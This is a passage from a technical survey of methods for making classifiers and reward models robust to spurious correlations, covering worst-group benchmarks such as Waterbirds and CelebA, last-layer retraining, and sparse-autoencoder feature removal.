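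The results also complicate the assumption that networks learn the spurious feature first. According to the paper, methods that rely on a network's default behaviour should allow for how much that behaviour changes with the training settings. The more robust networks were also easier to compress. A network that relies on the harder feature may therefore have a shorter description, possibly because it has fewer exceptions to memorise.

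### Assuming that the group boundary is simple

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) applies simplicity to the groups instead of the intended rule. It assumes that, among examples with the same label, a simple property such as the background separates the groups. The method builds on distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to do well under the worst reweighting of the data from some permitted set:

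min over models h, max over weightings w in W(γ), of E[w(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y)].

An adversary chooses the example weights to make the model's loss as large as possible. If it can choose freely, it may put the most weight on scattered examples that are difficult or mislabelled. The set W(γ) therefore contains only weightings that the adversary can describe with at most γ bits beyond a fixed prior. In practice, the adversary is a small network that receives the model's internal features and the label, and a penalty limits how much of this information it can use.

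| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| DRO without the limit | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 86.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

These worst-group accuracies show that limiting the adversary helps a great deal, but only enough to match Just Train Twice. Bitrate-constrained DRO clearly outperformed Just Train Twice when the researchers randomly changed some training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. Their explanation is that no simple property picks out randomly mislabelled examples.

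That explanation may be incomplete, because the adversary also receives the label. If 5% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, the land-background pictures labelled "waterbird" would include about 53 real waterbirds and 175 mislabelled landbirds. Most of the labels in this group would be wrong even though the group is simple.

A simple boundary also cannot show which feature is intended. In Lin and colleagues' digit example, "colour contradicts the label" and "shape contradicts the label" define equally simple groups. Like Just Train Twice, the method therefore still assumes that the feature the model has learned is the spurious one, and it needs exceptions in the training data. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also uses some group labels in a validation set to choose its settings, though it did reasonably well on some datasets with a validation set that was merely balanced.

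## Using a small balanced validation set

Most of the repair methods described so far use a validation set with group labels, usually to choose their settings. These methods still depend on a small amount of shifted data, even if they train without group labels. If the groups in the validation set are equally large, the spurious feature does not predict the label there. If the set has the same skew as the training set, developers can use the group labels to weight the groups equally or look only at the group where the model performs worst, which has much the same effect.

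Lin and colleagues' digit example shows what the group labels contribute. In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, whichever of them is invariant. If developers resample the data so that colour no longer predicts the label, shape matches it 75% of the time and colour 50%. If they balance by shape instead, colour matches it 85% of the time and shape 50%. They can build either set whichever feature is invariant, so the information about which feature is spurious comes entirely from the person who decided what to balance.

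### Refitting the last layer

An image classifier computes a list of features φ(x) from a picture, and its last layer adds them up with weights w to produce a score. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which changes only those weights:

1. Train an ordinary network on the whole training set.
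2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. From the validation set, take every example in the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different samples, and average the weights.

With labels of −1 and +1, step 4 minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first sum is the usual loss for a linear classifier. The second is a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and its strength λ is the only setting to choose. The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 features, while the balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%.

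| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

These are worst-group accuracies. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while DFR needs them only for the validation set.

DFR assumes that the network has already learned the intended feature, because a new last layer can only recombine the features it receives. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the training set contained no exceptions, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background influenced its answers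 too much. Its score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which helps explain why new weights can remove one influence and keep the other.

The researchers also reversed the task, making the background the intended feature and the bird the spurious one. When bird and background are completely correlated, both tasks have the same training set and labels. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary test pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. A developer could therefore use the same network to sort either birds or landscapes, depending on the labels in the balanced set.

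Much of this knowledge of birds came from pretraining, in which the networks learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, though it still reached 85.0% on CelebA, which has far more training pictures. With pretrained features that had never been fine-tuned on Waterbirds, DFR reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, so training on the skewed set added only about four points.

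The premise failed when Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from random weights on pictures that joined a digit to a car or a truck, with complete correlation between digit and vehicle. The network's features were about as useful for telling cars from trucks as those of a network trained only on digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy. When 1% of the training pictures broke this correlation, refitting the last layer worked almost as well as training a network on the vehicles alone. Refitting also worked well under complete correlation when the harder half of the picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. DFR is therefore least reliable when the correlation is complete and the intended feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one.

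Exceptions can be more useful if the network has not trained on them. DFR reached 80.7% on CelebA when Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced part of the original training set, and 89.0% when they kept the small groups out of the first stage and used them only for the last layer. This is probably because a network can memorise exceptions it has trained on, so it fits them without relying more on the intended feature.

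### Choosing the settings

Methods that train without group labels still have settings to choose, such as how long to train the first network in Just Train Twice. Liu and colleagues compared the results of choosing them by worst-group and by average accuracy on the validation set.

| Method | Dataset | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% | 1.39 |
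| Just Train Twice | CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% | 2.00 |
| Learning from Failure | Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% | 1.77 |
| Learning from Failure | CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% | 3.16 |

All four results in the "chosen by average" column are below the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, which was 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the repair methods, because Liu and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy to choose the settings for ordinary training. Still, most of the benefit of these methods depended on group labels in the validation set.

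Average accuracy is a bad guide because using the spurious feature raises it. On Waterbirds, the successful version of Just Train Twice had an average accuracy four points lower than ordinary training, so a developer who looked only at averages would have rejected it.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, found a second problem, in deciding when to stop training. At one stage of training on Waterbirds, accuracy on the exceptions kept rising while accuracy on the other pictures temporarily fell. Average accuracy therefore dipped while the network was improving on its worst group, and a developer who stopped at the best average so far would have missed the improvement.

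They call the resulting loss the Price of Unawareness and define it as

(best worst-group test accuracy over all settings tried) / (worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the best average validation accuracy).

A value of 1 means that the lack of group labels made no difference. On Waterbirds, the value was 1.36 for Just Train Twice, 1.32 for Learning from Failure and 1.03 for ordinary training. On CelebA, the values were 1.25, 1.68 and 1.01, respectively. With settings chosen by average accuracy, Just Train Twice scored 44.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds, no better than ordinary training at 44.9%. These accuracies are lower than those Liu and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the network was smaller.

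The standard Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so even a plain average over it measures performance without the spurious correlation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided this by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

A small validation set can be enough for choosing settings. Liu and colleagues cut theirs to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of its size. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the full set and 84.0%, 86.9% and 76.0% with the smaller ones. On CelebA, it stayed at 81.1% for the first two cuts and rose to 82.2% at a twentieth.

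Ten percent of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 pictures, of which about 13 show waterbirds on land. Five percent includes only six or seven of these, so a single mistake changes the measured accuracy on that group by about 15 percentage points. Five percent of the CelebA set has 993 faces but probably only eight or nine blond men, so the good result on CelebA may have involved some luck, or most of the settings tried may have worked about equally well.

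### How few examples are enough

Choosing between two known rules requires little data. Suppose that shape gives the correct label 75% of the time in a balanced set and colour 50% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Score each example +1 if only shape is right, −1 if only colour is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.25, and its variance per example is

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4375.

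With n examples, the standard error of the average is √(0.4375 / n). The expected score of 0.25 is three standard errors above zero when

n = 9 × 0.4375 / 0.25² = 63.

The two rules disagree on about half of these 63 examples. Where they disagree, shape should be right on about 24 examples and colour on about 8. If the better rule were right 90% of the time, 20 examples would be enough, compared with 441 if it were right only 60% of the time.

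Real repairs usually involve more than two candidate rules. With 63 examples, a rule that is right half the time has roughly a 0.13% chance of matching or beating shape. Among 1,000 independent rules of this kind, at least one probably would. With about 155 examples, the chance that any of the 1,000 would do so falls to 0.13%. The number of examples required grows slowly with the number of rules, but a last layer can combine 2,048 features in far more than 1,000 ways, which is why DFR needs hundreds of examples and a penalty on the weights.

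Collecting enough examples of rare groups is often the larger part of the work. If a model's accuracy on a group is about 75%, measuring it with a standard error of five points takes 75 examples from that group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a random sample with the same skew would need about 6,400 pictures to include 75 of them, which is more than the training set contains. For blond men in CelebA, it would need about 8,800. Developers can reduce this work if they know which group to look for and can search for it directly.

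A validation set balanced for one spurious feature may not be balanced for another. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, tested this with photographs of vehicles and animals, each joined to a smaller picture of a digit or a piece of clothing. The type of smaller picture matched the label 75% of the time, and its colour, red or green, matched it 95% of the time. They gave DFR group labels for the type but not for the colour. DFR's accuracy on the worst combination of label, type and colour was 42.7%, compared with 36.8% for ordinary training. With labels for both spurious features, DFR's accuracy would have been about 35 points higher.

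### Replacing the group labels with an assumption

Several methods try to avoid using group labels in both training and validation, and each relies on an assumption instead. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) assume that a simple classifier will rely on the spurious feature. Their method, uLA, usually starts by training a network on the images without labels, for example by teaching it to match two altered copies of the same image. It then freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on top of it to predict the labels. uLA uses this classifier's predictions in place of the spurious feature.

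A second network then learns the labels with the help of these predictions:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(h(x)_y + η log p̂(y | b)).

Here h(x)_y is the second network's score for label y, b is the simple classifier's prediction, p̂(y | b) is the fraction of training examples with that prediction that have label y, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose η is 1 and 95% of the pictures for which the simple classifier predicts "landbird" show landbirds. The added term then raises the score for "landbird" relative to "waterbird" by log(0.95 / 0.05), about 2.9. The second network can do well on most of these pictures without learning anything, but to classify a waterbird on land correctly, its own score for "waterbird" must exceed its score for "landbird" by more than 2.9. At test time, uLA drops the added term and uses only the second network's scores.

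The simple classifier also replaces the group labels in validation. With K classes, its predictions and the true labels divide the validation set into K² cells. The validation score is

(1 / K²) Σ over cells of the accuracy in that cell,

or, for Waterbirds and CelebA, the accuracy in the worst cell. uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. That is close to Just Train Twice on the first dataset and about five points better on the second, although Just Train Twice had group labels for choosing its settings.

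The score works only if the simple classifier gets wrong the examples that break the spurious correlation. If it fitted every label, it would make no errors, and the score would become ordinary accuracy. If it relied on the intended feature, the score would favour models that ignored that feature. Like Just Train Twice, uLA would presumably favour shape in the digit example even when colour was the intended feature.

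Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested uLA with some combinations of features missing from both the training and validation sets. The task was to name the shape of an object held by a robot arm. Each shape appeared in only some of the six colours during training, but in all six at test time.

| Colours seen per shape | Share of test combinations seen in training | Ordinary training | Group DRO | uLA |
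|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

Ordinary training reached an accuracy close to the share of combinations it had seen, and group labels did not help Group DRO because it had no examples of the missing groups to upweight. uLA did much better, but Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining. The results were very different when they gave the same procedure the true colours instead of the simple classifier's predictions, so the predictions were a poor substitute for colour. The pretraining used the same images without labels, so the gain came from learning from them differently, which is a change in inductive bias.

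EVaLS, from Ghaznavi and colleagues, refits the last layer as DFR does, but assumes that the trained network relies on the spurious feature. It splits a held-out dataset into two parts. From each class in the first part, it takes the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest, and refits the last layer on them. It then uses EIIL, from Creager and colleagues, to divide each class in the second part into two environments, and chooses the k that gives the highest accuracy in the worst environment. If the assumption holds, the high-loss examples should include many exceptions, and the environments should contain different shares of them.

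EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, a few points below DFR. On Waterbirds, its held-out data came from the balanced validation set, so it used shifted data even though it did not use the group labels. The CelebA result is better evidence that repair can work without shifted data, because that validation set has about the same skew as the training set.

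The method also depends on EIIL finding useful environments. In one of the two Waterbirds classes, the share of exceptions differed by 50.5 percentage points between the environments. In three classes from CivilComments and MultiNLI, the difference was less than two points. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat both datasets as outside the method's scope.

They write that EVaLS is consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem because it does not identify spurious features and only makes a model rely less on its shortcuts. That is correct, but a developer still has to know that the model learned a shortcut. If it did, assuming so can be more useful than having incomplete group labels. In the test with type and colour, EVaLS reached 51.2% with no group labels, while DFR reached 42.7% with labels for type.

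SELF, from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), refits the last layer on examples where the trained network's outputs are very different from those of a version from earlier in training. It comes close to DFR's results using class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data and no group labels for refitting. It assumes that disagreement between the two versions identifies useful exceptions. Ghaznavi and colleagues note that it still needs group labels to choose its settings.

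In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide pictures into regions without human labels, sort the regions into recurring concepts such as trees or water, and sample the training pictures so that rare combinations of concept and class appear more often. The method assumes that the intended and spurious features occupy different parts of the picture. This fits birds and backgrounds better than hair colour and gender.

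The CoBalT method scored 90.6% on Waterbirds whether human group labels or average validation accuracy determined when to stop training. On CelebA, it scored 88.0% with the group labels and 81.1% with average accuracy. The balanced validation set may explain why average accuracy worked so well on Waterbirds. With groups inferred from the concepts instead, CoBalT scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA.

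Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid choosing extra settings. Their method, TAB, records the loss of every training example throughout training and divides each class into two clusters based on these histories. It assumes that the smaller cluster contains a high share of exceptions, and repeats examples from it until the two clusters are the same size. On Waterbirds, the smaller clusters contained only 41% of the exceptions, so TAB did not repeat the rest.

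TAB raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 55.9% on Waterbirds and from 34.8% to 40.0% on CelebA. Its Price of Unawareness is exactly 1, as it is for any method with no settings to choose, regardless of how well the method works. On Waterbirds, Learning from Failure had a Price of Unawareness of 1.32 and scored 51.1% with settings chosen by average accuracy, so its best setting reached about 67.5%. A developer with a few group labels might have found that setting and done better than with TAB.

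## Letting people judge which internal features are relevant

The fourth assumption is that a person who looks inside a trained model can recognise which of the features it responds to are irrelevant to the task. With this assumption, developers don't need a small balanced set, which captures what they want but requires someone to find and label examples that break the correlation.

A person's choice of which features to remove depends on what the model is for, unlike a choice based on an early network's mistakes or a simplicity prior. No statistic of the training data contains that information. Someone sorting biographies by profession would remove features that respond to "she", while someone sorting the same biographies by gender would remove features that respond to "hospital".

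In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed gender from one classifier and profession from another. The first was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. On balanced test data, its answers matched gender 77% of the time and profession 72%. Removing gender raised profession accuracy to 91%. The second, built on the larger Gemma-2-2B, relied mostly on profession, with 86% accuracy against 64% for gender, so the researchers removed profession and raised gender accuracy to 83%. A method that assumes the classifier has learned the spurious feature would have removed profession from the second classifier even if the developer wanted to keep it.

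### From activations to readable features

At every layer, a language model turns each word of a text into a list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few fixed directions:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x).

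Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how active that direction is on this input, b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the sum fails to explain. Training minimises

‖ε(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Each direction is an SAE feature, and the full set is a dictionary. Since only a few SAE features are active on any word, a person can collect the passages where an SAE feature is most active and look for what they have in common. The dictionary is trained on ordinary text, without task labels.

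### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* tested its editing procedure, SHIFT, on Bias in Bios with complete correlation, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M. The researchers trained 16 dictionaries for different points in the network, each with 32,768 SAE features, which makes about half a million in all. They then took four steps:

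1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if each SAE feature were zero, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67.
2. Read each of the 67. The person judging sees the passages of general text on which it is most active, and the words whose probability changes most without it. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
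3. Set those 55 to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Retrain the classifier on the same biographies, with the 55 still at zero. This step is optional.

For a biography x with label y, the effect in the first step is

log C(y | x) − log C(y | x, fᵢ = 0),

where C is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Calculating this exactly would take a separate run for every SAE feature, so the researchers estimated it from gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

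The first step cannot separate gender from profession, because both help on the training biographies and removing either one tends to raise the loss. They are separated only in the second step, when people read the features.

The researchers measured the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Half of these people break the correlation, so a classifier's answer for them matches either profession or gender but not both. The last column gives the share of these cases in which the answer matches profession, which works out to 0.5 plus the classifier's profession accuracy minus its gender accuracy.

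| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Matches profession in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| 55 SAE features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| 55 SAE features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
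| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

After retraining, the repaired classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, and its worst-group accuracy was only three points lower. Retraining on completely correlated biographies could have made the classifier rely on gender again, but gender accuracy fell a little further, so there was apparently little gender information left to relearn.

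For the fourth row, the researchers used labelled data instead of the person's judgement to choose which features to remove. They removed the 55 SAE features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. Overall accuracy was the same as with the person's choices, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. Some features that help to detect gender may also help to detect profession, and a person can decide to keep those.

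The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons and gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

### What has to be true for this to work

The result depends on four conditions:

- The model represents the intended and the spurious feature with different SAE features.
- The dictionary contains the ones that carry the spurious feature.
- People can tell what each one responds to.
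- The person judging knows what the developers want.

The first condition can fail because a large dictionary may split one concept, such as gender, into many narrow features, and a person has to find and remove all of them. Features can also have arbitrary gaps. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for dictionaries, describes how an SAE feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest, because more specific features represent those words instead. Someone who removed a "female pronoun" feature with such gaps would leave part of the signal in place without noticing.

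The second condition is never fully met. In the Pythia-70M dictionaries, the unexplained part ε(x), which a person cannot read, accounts for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite an estimate that a concept found once in a billion words or word pieces may need a dictionary with a billion entries. They therefore trained the dictionaries further on text resembling a few of the biographies, which raised worst-group accuracy after SHIFT by 12.5%. This is good evidence that the dictionary matters, but it doesn't test repair without shifted data, because they used the balanced set to choose which SAE features to remove.

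Gender and profession are an easy pair for the last two conditions, because most people would agree that a pronoun is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. An SAE feature that responds to words about caring for others would be harder to judge, since it could reflect the work of nursing or a stereotype about women. Reading more passages would not settle whether the developers want the classifier to use it.

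### Was the test too easy?

Critics argued in 2025 that Bias in Bios cannot show whether SHIFT is useful, because a few words reveal gender. If pronouns and gendered titles are deleted from the training biographies, a linear classifier trained on the model's first layer reaches 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. This matches SHIFT with retraining and needs no dictionary. With the same deletion, a classifier trained on the fourth layer, the layer SHIFT used, reaches only 86.5% accuracy.

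Most of SHIFT's gain also comes from single words. Of the 55 SAE features, 10 belong to the dictionary for the embedding, the stage at which the model has looked up each word but not yet combined it with its neighbours. Removing only these 10 gives 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 are removed. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) similarly got 86% with the embedding dictionary alone and 88% with all the dictionaries.

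The critics see this as a fault in the test, not in the method. That seems right. Deleting words rests on the same kind of judgement as SHIFT, since someone has to decide that gender is unwanted. But whoever deletes words must know in advance what the spurious feature is and which words express it, while SHIFT lets a person discover it by reading the list of 67 features. The biographies do not test that advantage, because anyone could have guessed beforehand that gender was the spurious feature. They also do not show that SHIFT can remove a feature spread over whole sentences, such as flattery.

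### Replacing the person

A person can read 67 SAE features quickly, but reading thousands would take a long time. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) gave the task to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they gave it five passages and the five words the feature promotes most, and it scored the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. It often gave related features a 0, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. Wrongly giving a profession-related feature a 0 leads to the removal of something the classifier needs.

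The researchers adjusted the instructions using 60 examples they had labelled by hand. The model's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance produced 50% agreement, these values would mean that the model and people agreed on 72% and 79% of the features. This level of agreement is usable for comparing dictionaries on average, but a developer repairing one classifier would probably want a person to check the list of features.

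A cheaper substitute is a probe, which is a simple linear classifier trained on the activations to detect the spurious feature. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use one in their spurious correlation removal score. They train a probe to predict gender, remove the SAE features that contribute most to its output, and calculate

(A_removed − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before),

where the three values are the profession accuracy after removal, before removal, and for a classifier trained directly on profession. By this formula, the person's choices in SHIFT score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining.

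On Gemma-2-2B, most types of SAE dictionary scored lower as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even though their reconstructions improved. The exception was a design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, which keeps broad concepts from splitting into fragments. The largest dictionary, or the one that reconstructs most accurately, may therefore not be the best choice for a repair.

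The probe reintroduces labelled information because it has to be trained on gender labels. If every professor in its training texts is a man and every nurse is a woman, the gender and profession labels are identical, so the probe can't separate the two. To isolate gender, it has to be trained on texts that include male nurses or female professors, or on other texts in which gender is unrelated to profession. The score is a sound way to compare dictionaries, but a developer who selects features with such a probe is using shifted data. The language model needs no such labels because it learned what "gender" means during its own training.

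### Formatting in hospital notes

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, August 2026) tests automatic judgement on a less artificial task. Mu and Chen used 49,832 discharge notes from intensive care to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Such notes contain templates, separators and standard phrases that may be linked to the outcome through local documentation habits.

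Their method, CAST, shows a language model the ten passages on which each SAE feature is most active. It repeats this three times and blocks a feature only if all three runs classify it as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' names, and as unrelated to mortality. The three runs agreed on whether a feature was an artefact in 88–93% of cases. CAST subtracts the blocked features from the activations and trains the later layers on what remains:

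h′ = h − Σ over blocked j of zⱼ vⱼ,

where h is the original list of activations, zⱼ is the activity of feature j and vⱼ is its direction. Whatever the dictionary failed to explain passes through unchanged. This protects clinical information that the dictionary missed, but also any artefacts it missed.

Mu and Chen then compared blocking artefact features with blocking the same number of features that the language model had labelled mortality-related. Blocking the artefact features improved predictions, while blocking the mortality-related ones made them worse. Since both tests removed the same number of features, having fewer features does not by itself explain the improvement. The language model's labels evidently contained information about which features the prediction needed.

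The improvement over simpler approaches was modest. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. It covers one type of dictionary at two layers of two clinical language models.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Deleting artefacts from the text | Blocking artefact features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
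| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

Blocking did better than deleting text in all four cases, though only slightly in one, and better than ordinary fine-tuning in three. This is some evidence that using SAE features can achieve more than deleting words.

However, all the notes came from one hospital, so this did not test the method on shifted data. If an artefact strongly predicted death at that hospital, blocking it should have lowered accuracy on these notes, much as removing the background would lower average accuracy on Waterbirds. Accuracy rose instead, so the blocked features may mostly have added noise. Mu and Chen also did not have clinicians check the labels, and they warn that features related to formatting or workflow may carry valid medical information.

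### Format and flattery in reward models

Reward models are a harder test, because the quality of an answer is harder to define than a person's profession. Tools can now propose candidates for removal. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for simple properties of a text that predict its label. On a benchmark of human preferences, it found known length and formatting effects without being told to look for them. In the safety questions, the strongest predictor was an apologetic refusal. A developer still has to decide whether that predictor is spurious, since refusing a dangerous request may be what the reward model should favour.

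Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, removed a preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown and then strip the markup without changing the words. They measured how much each SAE feature's activity differed between the two versions, and scored the feature by dividing its average difference by its variability, after rescaling both. They then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero.

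They tested six reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the better formatting, in the normal pairs both answers have the same formatting, and in the hard pairs the incorrect answer has the better formatting. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reward model | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
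| Subtracting the average difference in activations | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |
| Setting ten SAE features to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

Subtracting the whole difference between formatted and plain answers reduced accuracy on normal pairs almost to chance, so the models could barely judge content. Format and content overlap in the raw activations, and the dictionary separated them much better. But most of the preference for formatting seems to have survived the repair. Without that preference, easy and hard pairs should be about equally difficult, but the gap between them only shrank from 42 points to about 30.

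Unlike SHIFT, this method does not require anyone to read the SAE features to select them. Instead, someone has to suspect Markdown in advance and create pairs in which only the markup differs. Those pairs break the link between formatting and content, so they largely substitute for shifted data, although they need no quality labels. Sun and colleagues did inspect the selected features afterwards. One was active on the double asterisks that mark bold type, but it was automatically described as a feature for sections that highlight the key attributes of things. Someone who read only that description might have kept the feature as relevant to content.

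A sparse decomposition alone does not determine which feature represents which attribute, so *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise uses additional information to identify features for length, sycophancy and confidence. For length, it uses answers rewritten to be longer or shorter.

The biographies don't settle the case of flattery, and the tests of it so far are fairly simple. Sun and colleagues added small markers of politeness to incorrect answers, which lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and their method restored it to 66.0%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* added a sycophantic prefix to the training data, which lowered a standard reward model's score by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on new data. The drop was much smaller with the paper's own method, which learns separate causal and non-causal representations. Both tests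 use short pieces of text that a developer could also find and delete, so they don't show that a person could separate agreement with a user from correctness when the two are spread through a whole answer.

Judging features one at a time has a further weakness in reward models, because developers then train another model to maximise the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a penalty for length from a reward model's score and trained a small language model on the result. The language model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A person could correctly judge length irrelevant and still end up with a worse model, because training shifted to another spurious feature that nobody had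 removed.

### Asking people what the data leave out

People can also help before anyone looks inside a model. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, asked crowdworkers to suggest unmeasured causes, meaning influences on an example that the dataset does not record. The workers saw a training input x with its label and described in their own words what else might explain it. Their answers became an extra variable c, which the model uses only in training. The method then minimises

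max over groups Q of E_Q[E[ℓ | x, c]],

where ℓ is the loss and Q can be any group that makes up at least a chosen share of the training data and that x and c can define. The model must therefore do well even if one of the suggested causes becomes much more common.

In one experiment, 10% of the training images of handwritten digits were upside down and another 10% were partly hidden, while every test image was upside down. Workers described what they thought had happened to each training image. Accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% with the workers' descriptions, and 52% with the true transformations. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the images, accuracy was 42%, so the gain came from what the workers had written.

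The second experiment used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a stop led to an arrest. Most of the training data came from Manhattan and 20% came from Brooklyn, while all the test data came from Brooklyn. Workers suggested causes such as drug activity or racism by whoever had called the police. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, and as before, shuffling the answers removed the gain.

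Like other forms of reweighting, this method needs training data that contains some exceptions, which here were the upside-down digits and the stops in Brooklyn. It requires less human judgment than SHIFT, because people only have to suggest what might vary, not decide what the model should ignore.

The workers' answers resemble the side variables, such as dates or locations, in Lin and colleagues' ZIN. ZIN's conditions rule out a variable made from the label, but the workers had seen the label. In the police data, a classifier guessed the borough of a stop with 61.3% accuracy from the officers' reports alone, and 64.8% from the reports and the workers' words together. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the words carry information about location. But adding only the label, which records whether the police made an arrest, to the reports gave 65.9%, so the words may have revealed little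 about location beyond what the label does.

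## Choosing an assumption and checking it

A developer with a model and a training set but no labels from shifted data has to choose an assumption that the training set cannot confirm. The developer can still write the assumption down, look for outside evidence and test whatever parts of it they can.

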